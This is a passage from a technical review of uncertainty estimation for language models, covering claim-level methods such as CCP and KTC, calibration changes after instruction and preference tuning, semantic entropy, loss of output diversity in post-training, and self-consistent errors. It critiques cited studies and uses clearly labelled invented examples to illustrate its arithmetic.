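OpenAI's interface returned only five candidate tokens per position for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but this probably explains little of the gap, since cutting the number from ten to five lowered Vicuna's score by only 0.02. A likelier reason is that a model that makes few errors makes few that are easy to detect. GPT-4's Arabic biographies fit this explanation, with 92.5% of the checked claims supported and an AUROC of 0.56 for CCP, though that AUROC is based on only about 15 false claims.

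### Replacing the classifier with word statistics

Running an NLI model on ten candidates for every word takes time, so *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faster method, KTC, built on the same idea. If a model has written "and $1," and gives high probabilities to both "699" and "499", the two candidates produce conflicting prices. But when it has written "$1,699 with" and is choosing between "an" and "the", the choice doesn't affect the facts.

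KTC tells such cases apart by counting which tokens most often appear next to each candidate in Wikipedia. Prices have similar neighbours because one can replace another in a sentence, so KTC treats a large overlap between neighbours as a sign of contradiction. The test is crude. Synonyms had an average non-contradiction score of 0.86 and pairs of months 0.24, as intended, but pairs of different animals scored 0.83, almost the same as synonyms.

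The method puts these pairwise scores for the 24 most likely tokens into a matrix A. D is a diagonal matrix with the row sums of A, Π is a diagonal matrix with the token probabilities, and τ is a constant, usually 0.2 or 0.3:

K = exp(−τ(D − A))

M = Π^½ K Π^½, divided by its trace so that its eigenvalues λᵢ sum to 1

KTC = −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ

If all the candidates contradict one another, K is the identity matrix and KTC equals the ordinary entropy of the token probabilities. If no two contradict each other, M has one eigenvalue near 1 and the others near 0, so KTC is close to zero however widely the model spreads its probability among them.

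Dentan and colleagues tested the method on answers from 16 models in English, French, German and Spanish. On 9,359 claims with human labels, the best version of CCP had an AUROC of 0.69, KTC had 0.68, plain token entropy had 0.67 and the probability of the written tokens had 0.66. On 19,884 claims with automatic labels, the order was the same and the scores ran from 0.73 to 0.77. So on these answers, complex methods for removing irrelevant doubt improved AUROC by only a few hundredths.

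KTC was better than CCP at picking out a small number of very suspicious claims. On average, up to the point where each method had caught a fifth of the errors, 78% of the claims KTC flagged were wrong, compared with 69% for CCP. This advantage disappeared on the automatically labelled claims, where both reached about 94%. The result on the human labels may also slightly overstate KTC's performance, since Dentan and colleagues used the same data to choose its settings.

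The two groups disagree about how much time CCP adds. Fadeeva and colleagues found that it took only 8% longer than generating the biographies and reading off plain probabilities. Dentan and colleagues found that it added between 40% and 163% to the generation time on a GPU, while KTC added about 6% on an ordinary processor. They also found that CCP did badly with a small NLI model, whereas Fadeeva and colleagues had found that one with 22 million parameters worked as well as one with 350 million. The choice of classifier and the languages may contribute to this difference.

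### Multiple-choice questions before and after tuning

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these complications, so it is easier to see how tuning affects a model's confidence in a fact, but only for this answer format.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest base models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, including TruthfulQA, when the prompt labeled the options with letters. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration much worse, even for the largest model.

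"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" briefly examines models after RLHF and finds them badly miscalibrated. Raising the sampling temperature to 2.5, which flattens the probabilities, largely corrects this on three different tests. We would expect that result if RLHF had mostly made well-calibrated probabilities more extreme.

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training. It plotted the model's confidence in each answer option against how often that option was right, using part of MMLU, a collection of four-option questions from 57 subjects. The pretrained model's points lay close to the diagonal, which marks perfect calibration. Calibration was significantly worse after post-training. The plots became the standard illustration of the problem, but they cover only one model and don't separate the stages of post-training.

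*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) repeated the comparison on open models, testing the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on MMLU, ARC-Easy (grade-school science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). The researchers measured confidence both by the probability the model gave to its chosen answer and by asking the model to state its confidence as a number. The table shows ECE before and after tuning.

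| Model | Questions | Token probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 0.044 → 0.213 | 0.408 → 0.298 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Easy | 0.069 → 0.113 | 0.353 → 0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CommonsenseQA | 0.016 → 0.127 | 0.591 → 0.470 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 0.012 → 0.223 | 0.366 → 0.354 |
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Easy | 0.084 → 0.102 | 0.108 → 0.119 |
| Mistral-7B | CommonsenseQA | 0.051 → 0.152 | 0.249 → 0.276 |
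| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 0.005 → 0.059 | 0.166 → 0.237 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Easy | 0.080 → 0.085 | 0.330 → 0.085 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CommonsenseQA | 0.077 → 0.115 | 0.240 → 0.159 |

Tuning made the token probabilities less calibrated in all nine cases, but by very different amounts. On MMLU, the accuracy of Qwen and Mistral changed by only 0.1 percentage points, so their much larger calibration errors must come almost entirely from higher confidence. Llama's accuracy rose from 64.1% to 68.4%, which may have offset some of its extra confidence. On ARC-Easy, where all the models got at least 80% right, there was less room for overconfidence, and calibration worsened only slightly.

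Stated confidence had a higher ECE than token probability in 17 of the 18 comparisons, and the two tied for the tuned Llama model on ARC-Easy. In contrast, Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence was better calibrated in tuned models.

Tuning narrowed the gap between the two measures in eight of the nine pairs, but a narrower gap didn't always mean that either measure had improved. For Llama on ARC-Easy, stated confidence did improve. For Mistral on MMLU, stated confidence hardly changed, and the gap narrowed because the token probabilities became much worse. Llama on MMLU was the one pair where the gap grew, though only slightly, and both measures got worse.

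The chat template, the formatting that separates a user's turns from the assistant's, also contributes to the rise in ECE. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tests tuned models on MMLU with and without it. Most of the rise appeared without the template, and adding it raised ECE by a further 0.027 on average.

### Miscalibrated probabilities that still rank answers

These ECE figures don't measure whether a tuned model still gives its right answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested this for 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets. For each answer, they recorded the probability the model gave to the letter it chose.

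Most of the models were clearly overconfident, but the token probabilities of the ten most accurate ones still distinguished right from wrong answers better than chance in 99 of 100 tests. Average AUROC ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, which is close to guessing, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo. More accurate models tended to have higher AUROC (correlation 0.83), but accuracy had no significant correlation with calibration error (−0.21).

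A ranking of this quality is useful even if the probabilities themselves are wrong. Plaut and colleagues used only 20 labelled questions to choose a probability threshold, and let the models decline to answer when the probability fell below it. A right answer earned one point, declining earned none, and a wrong answer lost two. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score per 100 questions rose from 1.7 to 27.0, and Llama 3 70B's rose from 35.2 to 46.5.

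Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts a model's uncertainty information but does not erase it. Other studies provide good support for the distortion. The tests show that some useful information remains, but not how much was lost, because all 14 models had already been tuned. If tuning had lowered a model's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.80, the tests would have measured only the 0.80, which would have looked like a success.

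Very high confidence can also make answers impossible to rank by confidence. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o Mini had a raw confidence of 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. Rescaling cannot separate answers that are tied at 1.0.

Success on multiple-choice questions also doesn't carry over to claims in long answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.76 on the multiple-choice questions, but Fadeeva and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.54 on the claims in its biographies, or 0.58 with CCP. The questions, the labels and perhaps the version of the model differed between the tests, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

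### Whether larger models have better token probabilities

Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration on multiple-choice questions improved with size in almost all cases. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports a similar result for questions from the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen answer a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at similar confidence. These two models differ in more than size, though, so the comparison is better evidence about model generations than about parameter count.

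Nakkiran and colleagues found no such trend in base models when they grouped open answers by meaning. The answer format may explain the difference. To be calibrated on a multiple-choice question, a model has to match its knowledge to the letters A to D, and small models may be bad at this. Kadavath and colleagues found support for this explanation: showing the model five solved examples improved calibration without teaching it the facts in question. They also expected calibration to fail if the prompt didn't show the options, because the probability would be split among different wordings of the same answer. Grouping answers by meaning removes this problem.

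The advantage of larger base models on multiple-choice questions may also have shrunk. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* gives ECE on MMLU for a smaller and a larger model in each of three recent families. The tuned versions use the chat template.

| Family | Sizes (billion parameters) | Base ECE | Tuned ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 → 70 | 0.066 → 0.057 | 0.167 → 0.109 |
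| Qwen3 | 4 → 30 | 0.043 → 0.040 | 0.242 → 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 → 27 | 0.062 → 0.103 | 0.421 → 0.245 |

Among the base models, size makes little difference for Llama and Qwen, and the larger Gemma model is worse. One possible reason is that small models now train on far more text. The models in the 2022 tests were trained on 850 billion tokens, about a seventh of Olmo 3's pretraining total.

After tuning, the larger model has the lower ECE in every family. This may reflect its higher accuracy rather than a better ability to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model always gives its chosen answer a probability of 1, its ECE equals its error rate, so its ECE falls as its accuracy rises. The tuned Gemma models come close to this case. They got 42% and 26% of the questions wrong, and their ECEs were 0.42 and 0.25.

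Plaut and colleagues may have found no significant correlation between accuracy and calibration error because they compared models from seven different families. Differences between tuning recipes could easily hide a trend within each family. With only 14 models, their correlation of −0.21 is also compatible with a moderate real effect.

Size improves ranking more clearly, although the benefit seems to come mainly from larger models' greater knowledge. In tests by Plaut and colleagues, AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.60 to 0.69 across the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, and from 0.71 to 0.82 between Llama 3 8B and 70B. But Llama 3 8B had a slightly higher AUROC than Llama 2 70B, with nearly the same accuracy and about a ninth of the parameters. Mixtral 8x7B was larger and more accurate than Mistral 7B but ranked its answers slightly worse. Across the 12 models of known size,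 AUROC had a correlation of 0.58 with size, which was weaker than its correlation with accuracy.

Neither test of CCP isolates the effect of model size for claims in long answers. The biography tests used four English-language models, each from a different developer, and Dentan and colleagues report averages over all 16 of their models. The multiple-choice trend may not hold for long answers, because every model answers the same exam questions, but a stronger model writing a biography may leave out the false claims that are easiest to catch.

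## What preference tuning does to agreement between samples

Agreement over ten samples can take only eleven values, so it is a coarser signal than token probability. If preference tuning pushes a model's probabilities towards 1, most claims could score ten out of ten. Agreement would then no longer distinguish between those claims, even where token probability still does.

### Semantic entropy and why it can be zero

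Agreement measures the support for one particular answer. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how widely all the answers to a question scatter. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the procedure. The model answers the same question several times. An NLI model then compares the answers in pairs and puts two of them in the same group if each follows from the other. The score is the entropy over the groups:

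semantic entropy = −Σ p(group) · log p(group)

If the model's probabilities are available, p(group) is the total probability of the sampled answers in that group divided by the total probability of all sampled answers. Otherwise, it is the share of samples in the group.

Suppose a model is asked ten times where Amelia Earhart landed after her solo Atlantic flight, and it answers Paris seven times, Northern Ireland twice and London once. The semantic entropy is 0.80 nats. If all ten answers had different meanings, it would be log 10, or 2.30 nats. If they all had the same meaning, they would form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy would be −1 · log 1 = 0.

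The score is zero whether the ten samples are all "Paris", which is false, or all "Northern Ireland", which is true, because the formula doesn't take correctness into account. Every question whose samples form a single group therefore gets the same score. Among these questions, every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied, so AUROC is exactly 0.5.

Ten samples is the usual number, and McCabe and colleagues found that it gives entropies that are too low on average, compared with those from 100 samples. Rare meanings often don't turn up among ten answers. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a small catch, and one of their corrections carries over:

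estimated number of meanings = k · n / (n − f₁)

Here n is the number of samples, k the number of groups and f₁ the number of groups with only one member. For the groups of seven, two and one answers above, the estimate is 3 · 10 / 9, or about 3.3 meanings. For ten identical answers, it is 1 · 10 / 10 = 1. The correction depends on answers that appear only once, so it has no effect when all the samples agree.

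### Ten samples from a sharpened model

Such ties can appear quickly, as in the earlier sharpening example, where tuning raises the probabilities of competing answers to the fourth power. Suppose a true claim has a probability of 0.90 and a false one has 0.70, each with a single rival, and we draw ten samples for each.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true claim | 0.90 | 0.9998 |
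| Probability of the false claim | 0.70 | 0.967 |
| Both claims score 10 out of 10 | 1% | 72% |
| The true claim scores higher | 81% | 28% |
| The false claim scores higher | 7% | 0.1% |

If a tie counts as half a win, agreement ranks this pair correctly 87% of the time before tuning and 64% after. The drop comes from ties, since the false claim almost never scores higher. Token probability avoids these ties because the two values, 0.9998 and 0.967, still differ.

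More samples would help, but a researcher would need about 90 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one answer that contradicts the false claim. Another option is a higher sampling temperature. If the competing answers differ in a single token, a temperature of 4 exactly undoes the fourth power. But it would also flatten the probabilities for every other word choice, and the text would probably become incoherent.

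### A test for collapsed answers

The fourth power is an invented figure, so the example can't show how often real models collapse this way. Liu (2026) tried to measure this in *The Alignment Tax* by drawing ten answers per question from several open models, mostly on TruthfulQA, and recording how often all ten fell into one group. The main tests capped answers at 40 tokens and used a much simpler grouping rule than the one above. Two answers belong together if the overlap between their pairs of adjacent characters is at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

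The table gives the results for the first 200 TruthfulQA questions. Zephyr is a chat model built from Mistral-7B by SFT and then DPO, and Tülu 3 is built from Llama 3.1 8B by SFT, DPO and RLVR.

| Model | Questions with a single group | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral-7B after SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
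| Zephyr, after SFT and DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT, DPO and RLVR | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The effect is large in Qwen and small or absent in the other models. For two other tuned models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral's own 7B Instruct, all samples fell into a single group on 5.5% and 1.0% of the questions, respectively. Tülu 3's answers were about as varied as its base model's, so preference tuning doesn't necessarily make a model's answers less varied.

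Liu attributes the collapse to DPO rather than SFT. The Zephyr chain supports this only weakly, because the rise from 1.5% to 4.0% is only from three questions to eight, and the average number of groups fell by about as much during SFT as during DPO. In the Tülu chain, the average fell during SFT and then rose again. No SFT-only version of Qwen3-14B is public, so we cannot tell how much of the one large effect in the table came from SFT.

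Of the 790 TruthfulQA questions, 40% had sampled answers that all fell into a single group. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.500 on these questions because it is zero for all of them. Token entropy, the average spread of the next-token probabilities over one answer, had an AUROC of 0.603, which is better than guessing but would disappoint most people trying to catch errors.

Ties explain only part of semantic entropy's weak performance. On questions with more than one group, it still reached only 0.572, against 0.587 for token entropy. If collapsed questions account for 40% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, they cause ties in only 16% of right-wrong pairs. Agreement between samples may also be a poor signal of truth on TruthfulQA because its questions involve common misconceptions.

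How agreement is scored also matters. Liu tested a method that averages the similarity between the model's main answer and each of five samples, without grouping the answers. Its AUROC over all 790 questions was 0.588, statistically indistinguishable from token entropy (0.599) and higher than semantic entropy (0.548). Grouping the samples therefore seems to discard some information.

The comparison of Qwen's base and tuned versions covers the number of groups but not AUROC, so it doesn't show whether the base model's more varied answers helped separate right from wrong. The base model averaged 9.26 groups per ten answers, and its semantic entropy averaged 2.16 nats, close to the maximum of 2.30. A score near its maximum on almost every question can't separate right answers from wrong ones much better than a score stuck at zero.

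### How far the numbers depend on the measure

Liu is the study's only author, and the choice of grouping method changes the headline figure enormously.

| Grouping method | Questions | Single group in tuned Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence embeddings | 790 | 79% |
| Character overlap | 790 | 40% |
| Character overlap | first 200 | 28.5% |
| NLI model | first 200 | 6% to 9% |

Sentence embeddings are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts, with similar lists for similar meanings. Grouping answers by their embeddings merges too many of them if the similarity cut-off is loose. According to Liu, NLI models do the opposite and split answers that carry the same message with different supporting details. That is plausible, but NLI grouping is also the standard method for semantic entropy, and fewer than a tenth of the questions collapse under it. Semantic entropy's AUROC with this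 grouping was still only 0.50 to 0.51, and collapse produces too few ties to be the main reason.

The results for different cut-offs raise further doubts because the main text and appendix contradict each other. In the main text, the share of cases where all samples form a single group rises from 28% to 55% as the required character overlap increases from 0.3 to 0.5. In the appendix, it falls from 59% to 28.7% between 0.2 and 0.6. Only a fall makes sense, since a stricter cut-off can split groups but never merge them. The results for the embedding cut-offs have the same contradiction.

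To check the embeddings, Liu grouped the same set of answers to 50 questions with two unrelated embedding models. All the answers to a question fell into a single group for 78% of the questions with one model and 92% with the other, but the correlation between the two models' group counts was only 0.033. Liu reads this as two independent confirmations of the same collapse, but the low correlation looks more like a reason to doubt the measurements, because two measures of the same thing should at least roughly agree on which questions show it.

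All the models were compressed to about four bits per weight. This can't explain the difference between the base and tuned Qwen models, since both were compressed the same way, but it might affect the absolute numbers. In a check on 30 questions with Mistral 7B Instruct, all the samples fell into a single group on 6.7% of the questions at one cut-off, for both the 4-bit and 8-bit versions. At a slightly looser cut-off, this happened on 63.3% of the questions for the 4-bit version and 26.7% for the 8-bit version.

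Answer length matters most for anyone interested in biographies, and here the study contains two results that appear to clash. In one test, the share of single groups fell from 32% with a 40-token limit to 10% at 100 tokens and 8% at 200. In another, 33.5% of the questions still had a single group at 200 tokens. Liu presents the later test as a larger repeat of the earlier one, but they have little in common:

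| | Falls to 8% | Stays at 33.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-14B | Mistral 7B Instruct |
| Questions | 50 | 200 |
| Grouping | character overlap | embeddings |

The results are therefore compatible, but neither confirms the other. The abstract compares the 33.5% with a 0% rate for the base model, but that 0% comes from the character-overlap test. Some of the fall to 8% may also come from the rule itself, since longer answers can differ more in wording while making the same point.

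The contrast within Qwen still holds. With the same grouping rule, questions and compression, the average number of groups fell from 9.26 to 3.58 after tuning. That drop is too large to dismiss, though it remains unclear how often the tuned model's answers actually share one meaning.

### Where in training the variety goes

Other research groups have also found a loss of variety, using different models and measures, so the evidence for the general effect doesn't depend on Liu's study. However, these groups disagree with Liu's explanation of the cause.

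In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its training stages on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code and stories. They drew 16 answers per prompt and measured the average distance between the answers' sentence embeddings. Olmo 3 comes in a Think version, which reasons in writing before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity each stage removed or restored, in percentage points.

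| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

In both versions, SFT removed more diversity than DPO. The Think model learned from reasoning examples written by only two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues suspect that this narrow source caused the loss. The Instruct model started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and had a second round of SFT on examples from more sources, which restored 24 of the 62 lost points. SFT can evidently reduce or increase diversity, depending on the examples. Models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the diversity but were much less accurate on most tasks.

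The Think model's written reasoning didn't cause the lack of variety in its answers either. When the researchers made it answer without reasoning first, its answers became less accurate on the harder tasks but no more varied.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also points to SFT. The study prompted models to produce answers with given frequencies and measured the total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to match the target. This distance was 0.15, 0.26 and 0.34 higher for the tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen than for their base models. Mistral's developers describe their tuned model as trained with SFT but not RLHF. Further pretraining Qwen on trillions of tokens of code and other non-instruction text did not cause a similar increase.

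People have had suspicions of this kind since the GPT-3 era. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* describes informal tests by Conjecture, an AI safety company. A model fine-tuned on highly rated samples kept giving the same "random" number, while its successor trained with RLHF did not. The tests used only a few prompts, and readers who had used both models for poetry reported the opposite.

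Preference tuning and reinforcement learning still contribute to agreement between samples. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measured how surprising each new answer is to a model that has already read the earlier ones. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, surprise fell after SFT, again after DPO and again after RLVR. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that answers grew steadily more alike during reinforcement learning. Training on high-reward examples left the first token's probabilities much more concentrated than training on low-reward ones. Raising every answer's probability to the same power, as in the sharpening example, is therefore too simple a model of these changes.

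Tuning reduces variety more in larger models, at least in fiction. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, had models write stories that begin "Once upon a time". Another model gave each story single-word labels under eight headings, such as the main character's name, the location and the genre, and the researchers measured variety as the semantic entropy of these labels. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, which together ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, variety increased with size among base models but decreased with size among tuned models.

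Springer and colleagues found in their own training runs that a model's stories became less varied as it fitted the SFT examples better, and that adding more examples reduced variety further. This would explain the trend with size, because a large model can copy a narrow set of examples more closely than a small one.

### Less variety or fewer mistakes

Variety between samples can fall without harming a confidence signal. Suppose a model answers the same question sixteen times and gives eight right answers and eight different wrong ones. If it learns to get all sixteen right, its answers will vary less and their agreement should go up.

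*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) is the usual reference for early work on diversity. According to the summary in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025), it compared 7-billion-parameter models after SFT and after RLHF on summarising texts, and found that RLHF reduced the variety of both wording and meaning. A text has no single right summary, so this result is little evidence of whether agreement between samples still indicates that a claim is true.

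Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on tasks with checkable answers by measuring diversity again among correct answers only. If the loss is just as large there, the removal of wrong answers can't explain it. On grade-school and competition mathematics, 57% to 64% of the loss remained. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% remained, so nearly all the lost variety consisted of faulty programs. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, 83% remained.

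The loss also makes repeated sampling less useful. On the grade-school problems in GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by about 24 points. It raised the Think model's by only 0.4 points, partly because that model was already right 93% of the time. On TruthfulQA, the most common answer was right less often than a single answer for every model, including the base model. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the misconceptions built into the questions. The base model's result supports the suspicion that some of the poor scores in Liu's study come from the dataset rather than from tuning.

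Proskurina and colleagues also had the base and tuned versions of three models write five explanations for each answer to multiple-choice questions. After tuning, each model's explanations overlapped more in wording on all three sets of questions. On CommonsenseQA, this held even when the researchers kept only the questions on which both versions chose the same answer and cut the explanations to equal length, so mistakes don't fully explain the increase here either. In that test, two of the three models also used a wider range of word pairs within their explanations after tuning, so more varied word pairs within explanations don't show that the samples differ more from one another.

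Some researchers go further and argue that tuned models are more diverse in the sense that matters. Shypula and colleagues count only outputs that reach a minimum quality:

effective semantic diversity = number of different valid outputs / number of outputs

The test used 108 open-ended programming tasks. A program is valid if it runs without errors, and two programs count as the same if they give the same results on all test inputs. The score is the number of distinct valid programs divided by the total number generated. For example, a base model that writes 20 programs, of which 5 run and all 5 differ, would score 0.25. A tuned model that writes 20 programs, of which 18 run and show 9 different behaviours, would score 0.45. Preference-tuned models scored higher than base and SFT models on code and, with a graded version of the measure, on stories.

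This is the right measure for someone looking for a source of ideas. It is less relevant to detecting errors, where the comparison among valid outputs matters more. In that comparison, the preference-tuned models' programs were less varied. In the invented example, the share of valid programs that differ from one another falls from 100% to 50%. Validity is also a weak stand-in for truth, because a program can run without errors and still be wrong.

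*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) attributes most of the apparent loss of diversity after tuning to the removal of irrelevant or unhelpful content and the merging of several views into one answer. This is another reason to doubt that tuning simply destroys information. Asked an open question, a base model may give one view in one sample and a different view in the next. A tuned model tends to write a longer answer that includes several of these views, so its answers resemble each other more even though each contains more.

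Answer length complicates entropy measurements in a similar way. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, add up the entropy of every next-token choice in an answer and average the sum over many answers:

total entropy = average of Σₜ H(next token | prompt and text so far)

The total entropy of a model's answer, including the uncertainty about where it will end, equals the expected sum of the entropies at each token. Tuning lowered the average entropy per token for all three models on all four tasks. Total entropy also fell in mathematics, coding and sentence completion. In story writing, it fell by 64% for Llama 3.1 8B, hardly changed for Qwen3-8B and rose by 29% for Gemma 3 12B. Gemma's effective number of choices per token dropped from 8.7 to 2.2, but its figures imply that the average story grew from about 330 to 1,120 tokens,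 which more than offset the drop in entropy per token.

Cheng and colleagues also found that, with task and length held constant, entropy per token predicted differences in meaning between answers nearly three times as strongly after tuning as before. A tuned model's remaining uncertainty may therefore be more about content and less about wording. That would help token-based confidence signals, but the study didn't check whether the answers were true.

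### Claims in long answers

Semantic entropy is almost never zero for a whole biography, because a single different date is enough to put two biographies in different groups. Suppose two biographies each contain 25 claims, and each claim independently has a 95% chance of matching its counterpart. All 25 will match only 28% of the time. Even at 200 tokens, Liu's tuned Qwen model averaged 8.3 groups in ten samples. Collapse on long answers therefore has to be measured claim by claim.

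Claims bring in a kind of variation that short answers don't have. A short answer has to address the question, while a biography can leave a fact out. When agreement counts omissions as lack of support, the expected score of a claim is a product:

expected agreement = P(a sample covers the topic) × P(it makes this claim, if it covers the topic)

The first factor depends on what the model writes about, which may be unrelated to whether the claim is true. The second reflects the model's uncertainty about the fact. Tuning could change either factor, with opposite effects on the signal.

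Two example claims are that Earhart was born on July 24, 1897, which is true, and that she landed in Paris, which is false. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Birth date (true) | Paris (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| Every sample covers both topics | 1 × 0.9 = 0.90 | 1 × 0.6 = 0.60 |
| The competing facts are also sharpened | 1 × 0.9998 = 0.9998 | 1 × 0.84 = 0.84 |

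Before tuning, the false claim scores higher because most samples describe the landing and few give a birth date. If tuning makes the model cover the same topics every time, this difference in coverage disappears and the true claim moves ahead. Sharpening the facts by the fourth power then moves the scores closer together. The true claim still has the higher expected score, but with ten samples, both claims score ten out of ten about 16% of the time. If the model had started out 70% sure of Paris, the figure would be 72%, as in the short-answer example.

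Tuning could also narrow the choice of topics in a less helpful way. If the birth date appears in 30% of the base model's biographies and the same fourth power applies to the choice of whether to include it, it will appear in only 3% after tuning. When a biography does give the date, the other samples will almost never support it. Narrowing the choice of content therefore makes agreement less noisy for facts the model usually includes and noisier for facts it usually omits. Since most claims in a biography are facts the model usually includes, the overall effect could well be positive.

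The alternative formula described earlier leaves omissions out of the score, so the chance that a sample covers a claim no longer affects the score's expected value, though it still affects its reliability. If a birth date has a 30% chance of coverage, ten samples contain only three birth dates on average, and a score based on three votes is crude. If tuning makes coverage more consistent, this version of agreement gets more votes per claim. Sharpening of the facts can still affect the score.

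No study appears to have tested this reasoning by comparing a base model with its tuned version on claims in long answers, but existing results make parts of it plausible. If a tuned model's answer covers the content of several base-model answers, as *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found, a given fact should appear in more of the tuned model's samples. The stories that Springer and colleagues studied show that tuning narrows the choice of content in long texts, but details invented for a story can't be factually wrong.

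Studies that count factual claims don't compare tuned models with base models. *RELIC* (2023) took biographies whose claims Min and colleagues had labelled by hand, and scored each claim by the share of 20 new samples that supported it. The biographies came from InstructGPT and ChatGPT, which are both tuned models, and averaged 26 and 35 claims respectively. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) measured the variety of factual claims that models make about 155 topics and found that it has generally increased over time. Newer models differ from older ones in size, training data and tuning, so this trend can't be attributed to any one of them.

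A direct test would need biographies of the same people from a base model and its tuned version, with ten or more extra samples for each. It would also have to count omissions and contradictions separately, because a single agreement score could stay the same while one rose and the other fell.

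## Repeated errors and sampling agreement in larger models

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters, answered "baseball" in all three samples when asked what sport Masahito Noto plays. The correct answer is football. A wrong answer that a model repeats with the same meaning in every sample is called a self-consistent error, and it receives the highest possible score for sampling agreement.

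Preference tuning can produce repeated errors by making a model's samples more alike. Increasing a model's size can make these errors a bigger problem for sampling agreement in a different way, even if the larger model doesn't make more of them.

### Why AUROC can fall as accuracy rises

In an invented example, a small model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right. Of its 500 errors, 400 vary between samples and 100 are the same wrong answer in every sample. A larger model corrects 300 of the varying errors and none of the repeated ones. For both models, all samples agree on 90% of the questions they get right.

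| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 500 | 800 |
| Varying errors | 400 | 100 |
| Self-consistent errors | 100 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 80% |
| AUROC of agreement | 0.85 | 0.70 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, the agreement score here records only whether all the samples agree. A right answer outscores an error if its samples agree and the error's samples don't. The two tie if both sets of samples agree or both vary. Let u be the share of right answers with full agreement and s the share of errors that are self-consistent. Counting ties as half a win gives

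AUROC = ½ · (1 + u − s)

Here u is 0.9 for both models, while s rises from 0.2 to 0.5. AUROC falls because the remaining errors are harder to catch, as happened when the Earhart biography lost its two easiest errors. Agreement still detects each kind of error as well as before, so the fall is a composition effect.

The larger model is still the better one to use. Discarding every answer without full agreement leaves 550 answers from the small model, 18% of them wrong, and 820 from the large model, 12% of them wrong. But this filter removes 80% of the small model's errors and only 50% of the large model's.

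Larger models could also give right answers more consistently, which would counteract the effect of repeated errors. If the large model's samples agreed on all its right answers, the AUROC for agreement would be 0.75. Agreement becomes a worse confidence signal with size only if the share of wrong answers on which samples agree rises by more than the share of right answers on which they agree.

### Counting repeated errors from 1 to 72 billion parameters

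In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted both kinds of error in nine instruction-tuned models: five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models with 1 to 70 billion. The questions came from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions, and all the answers were short.

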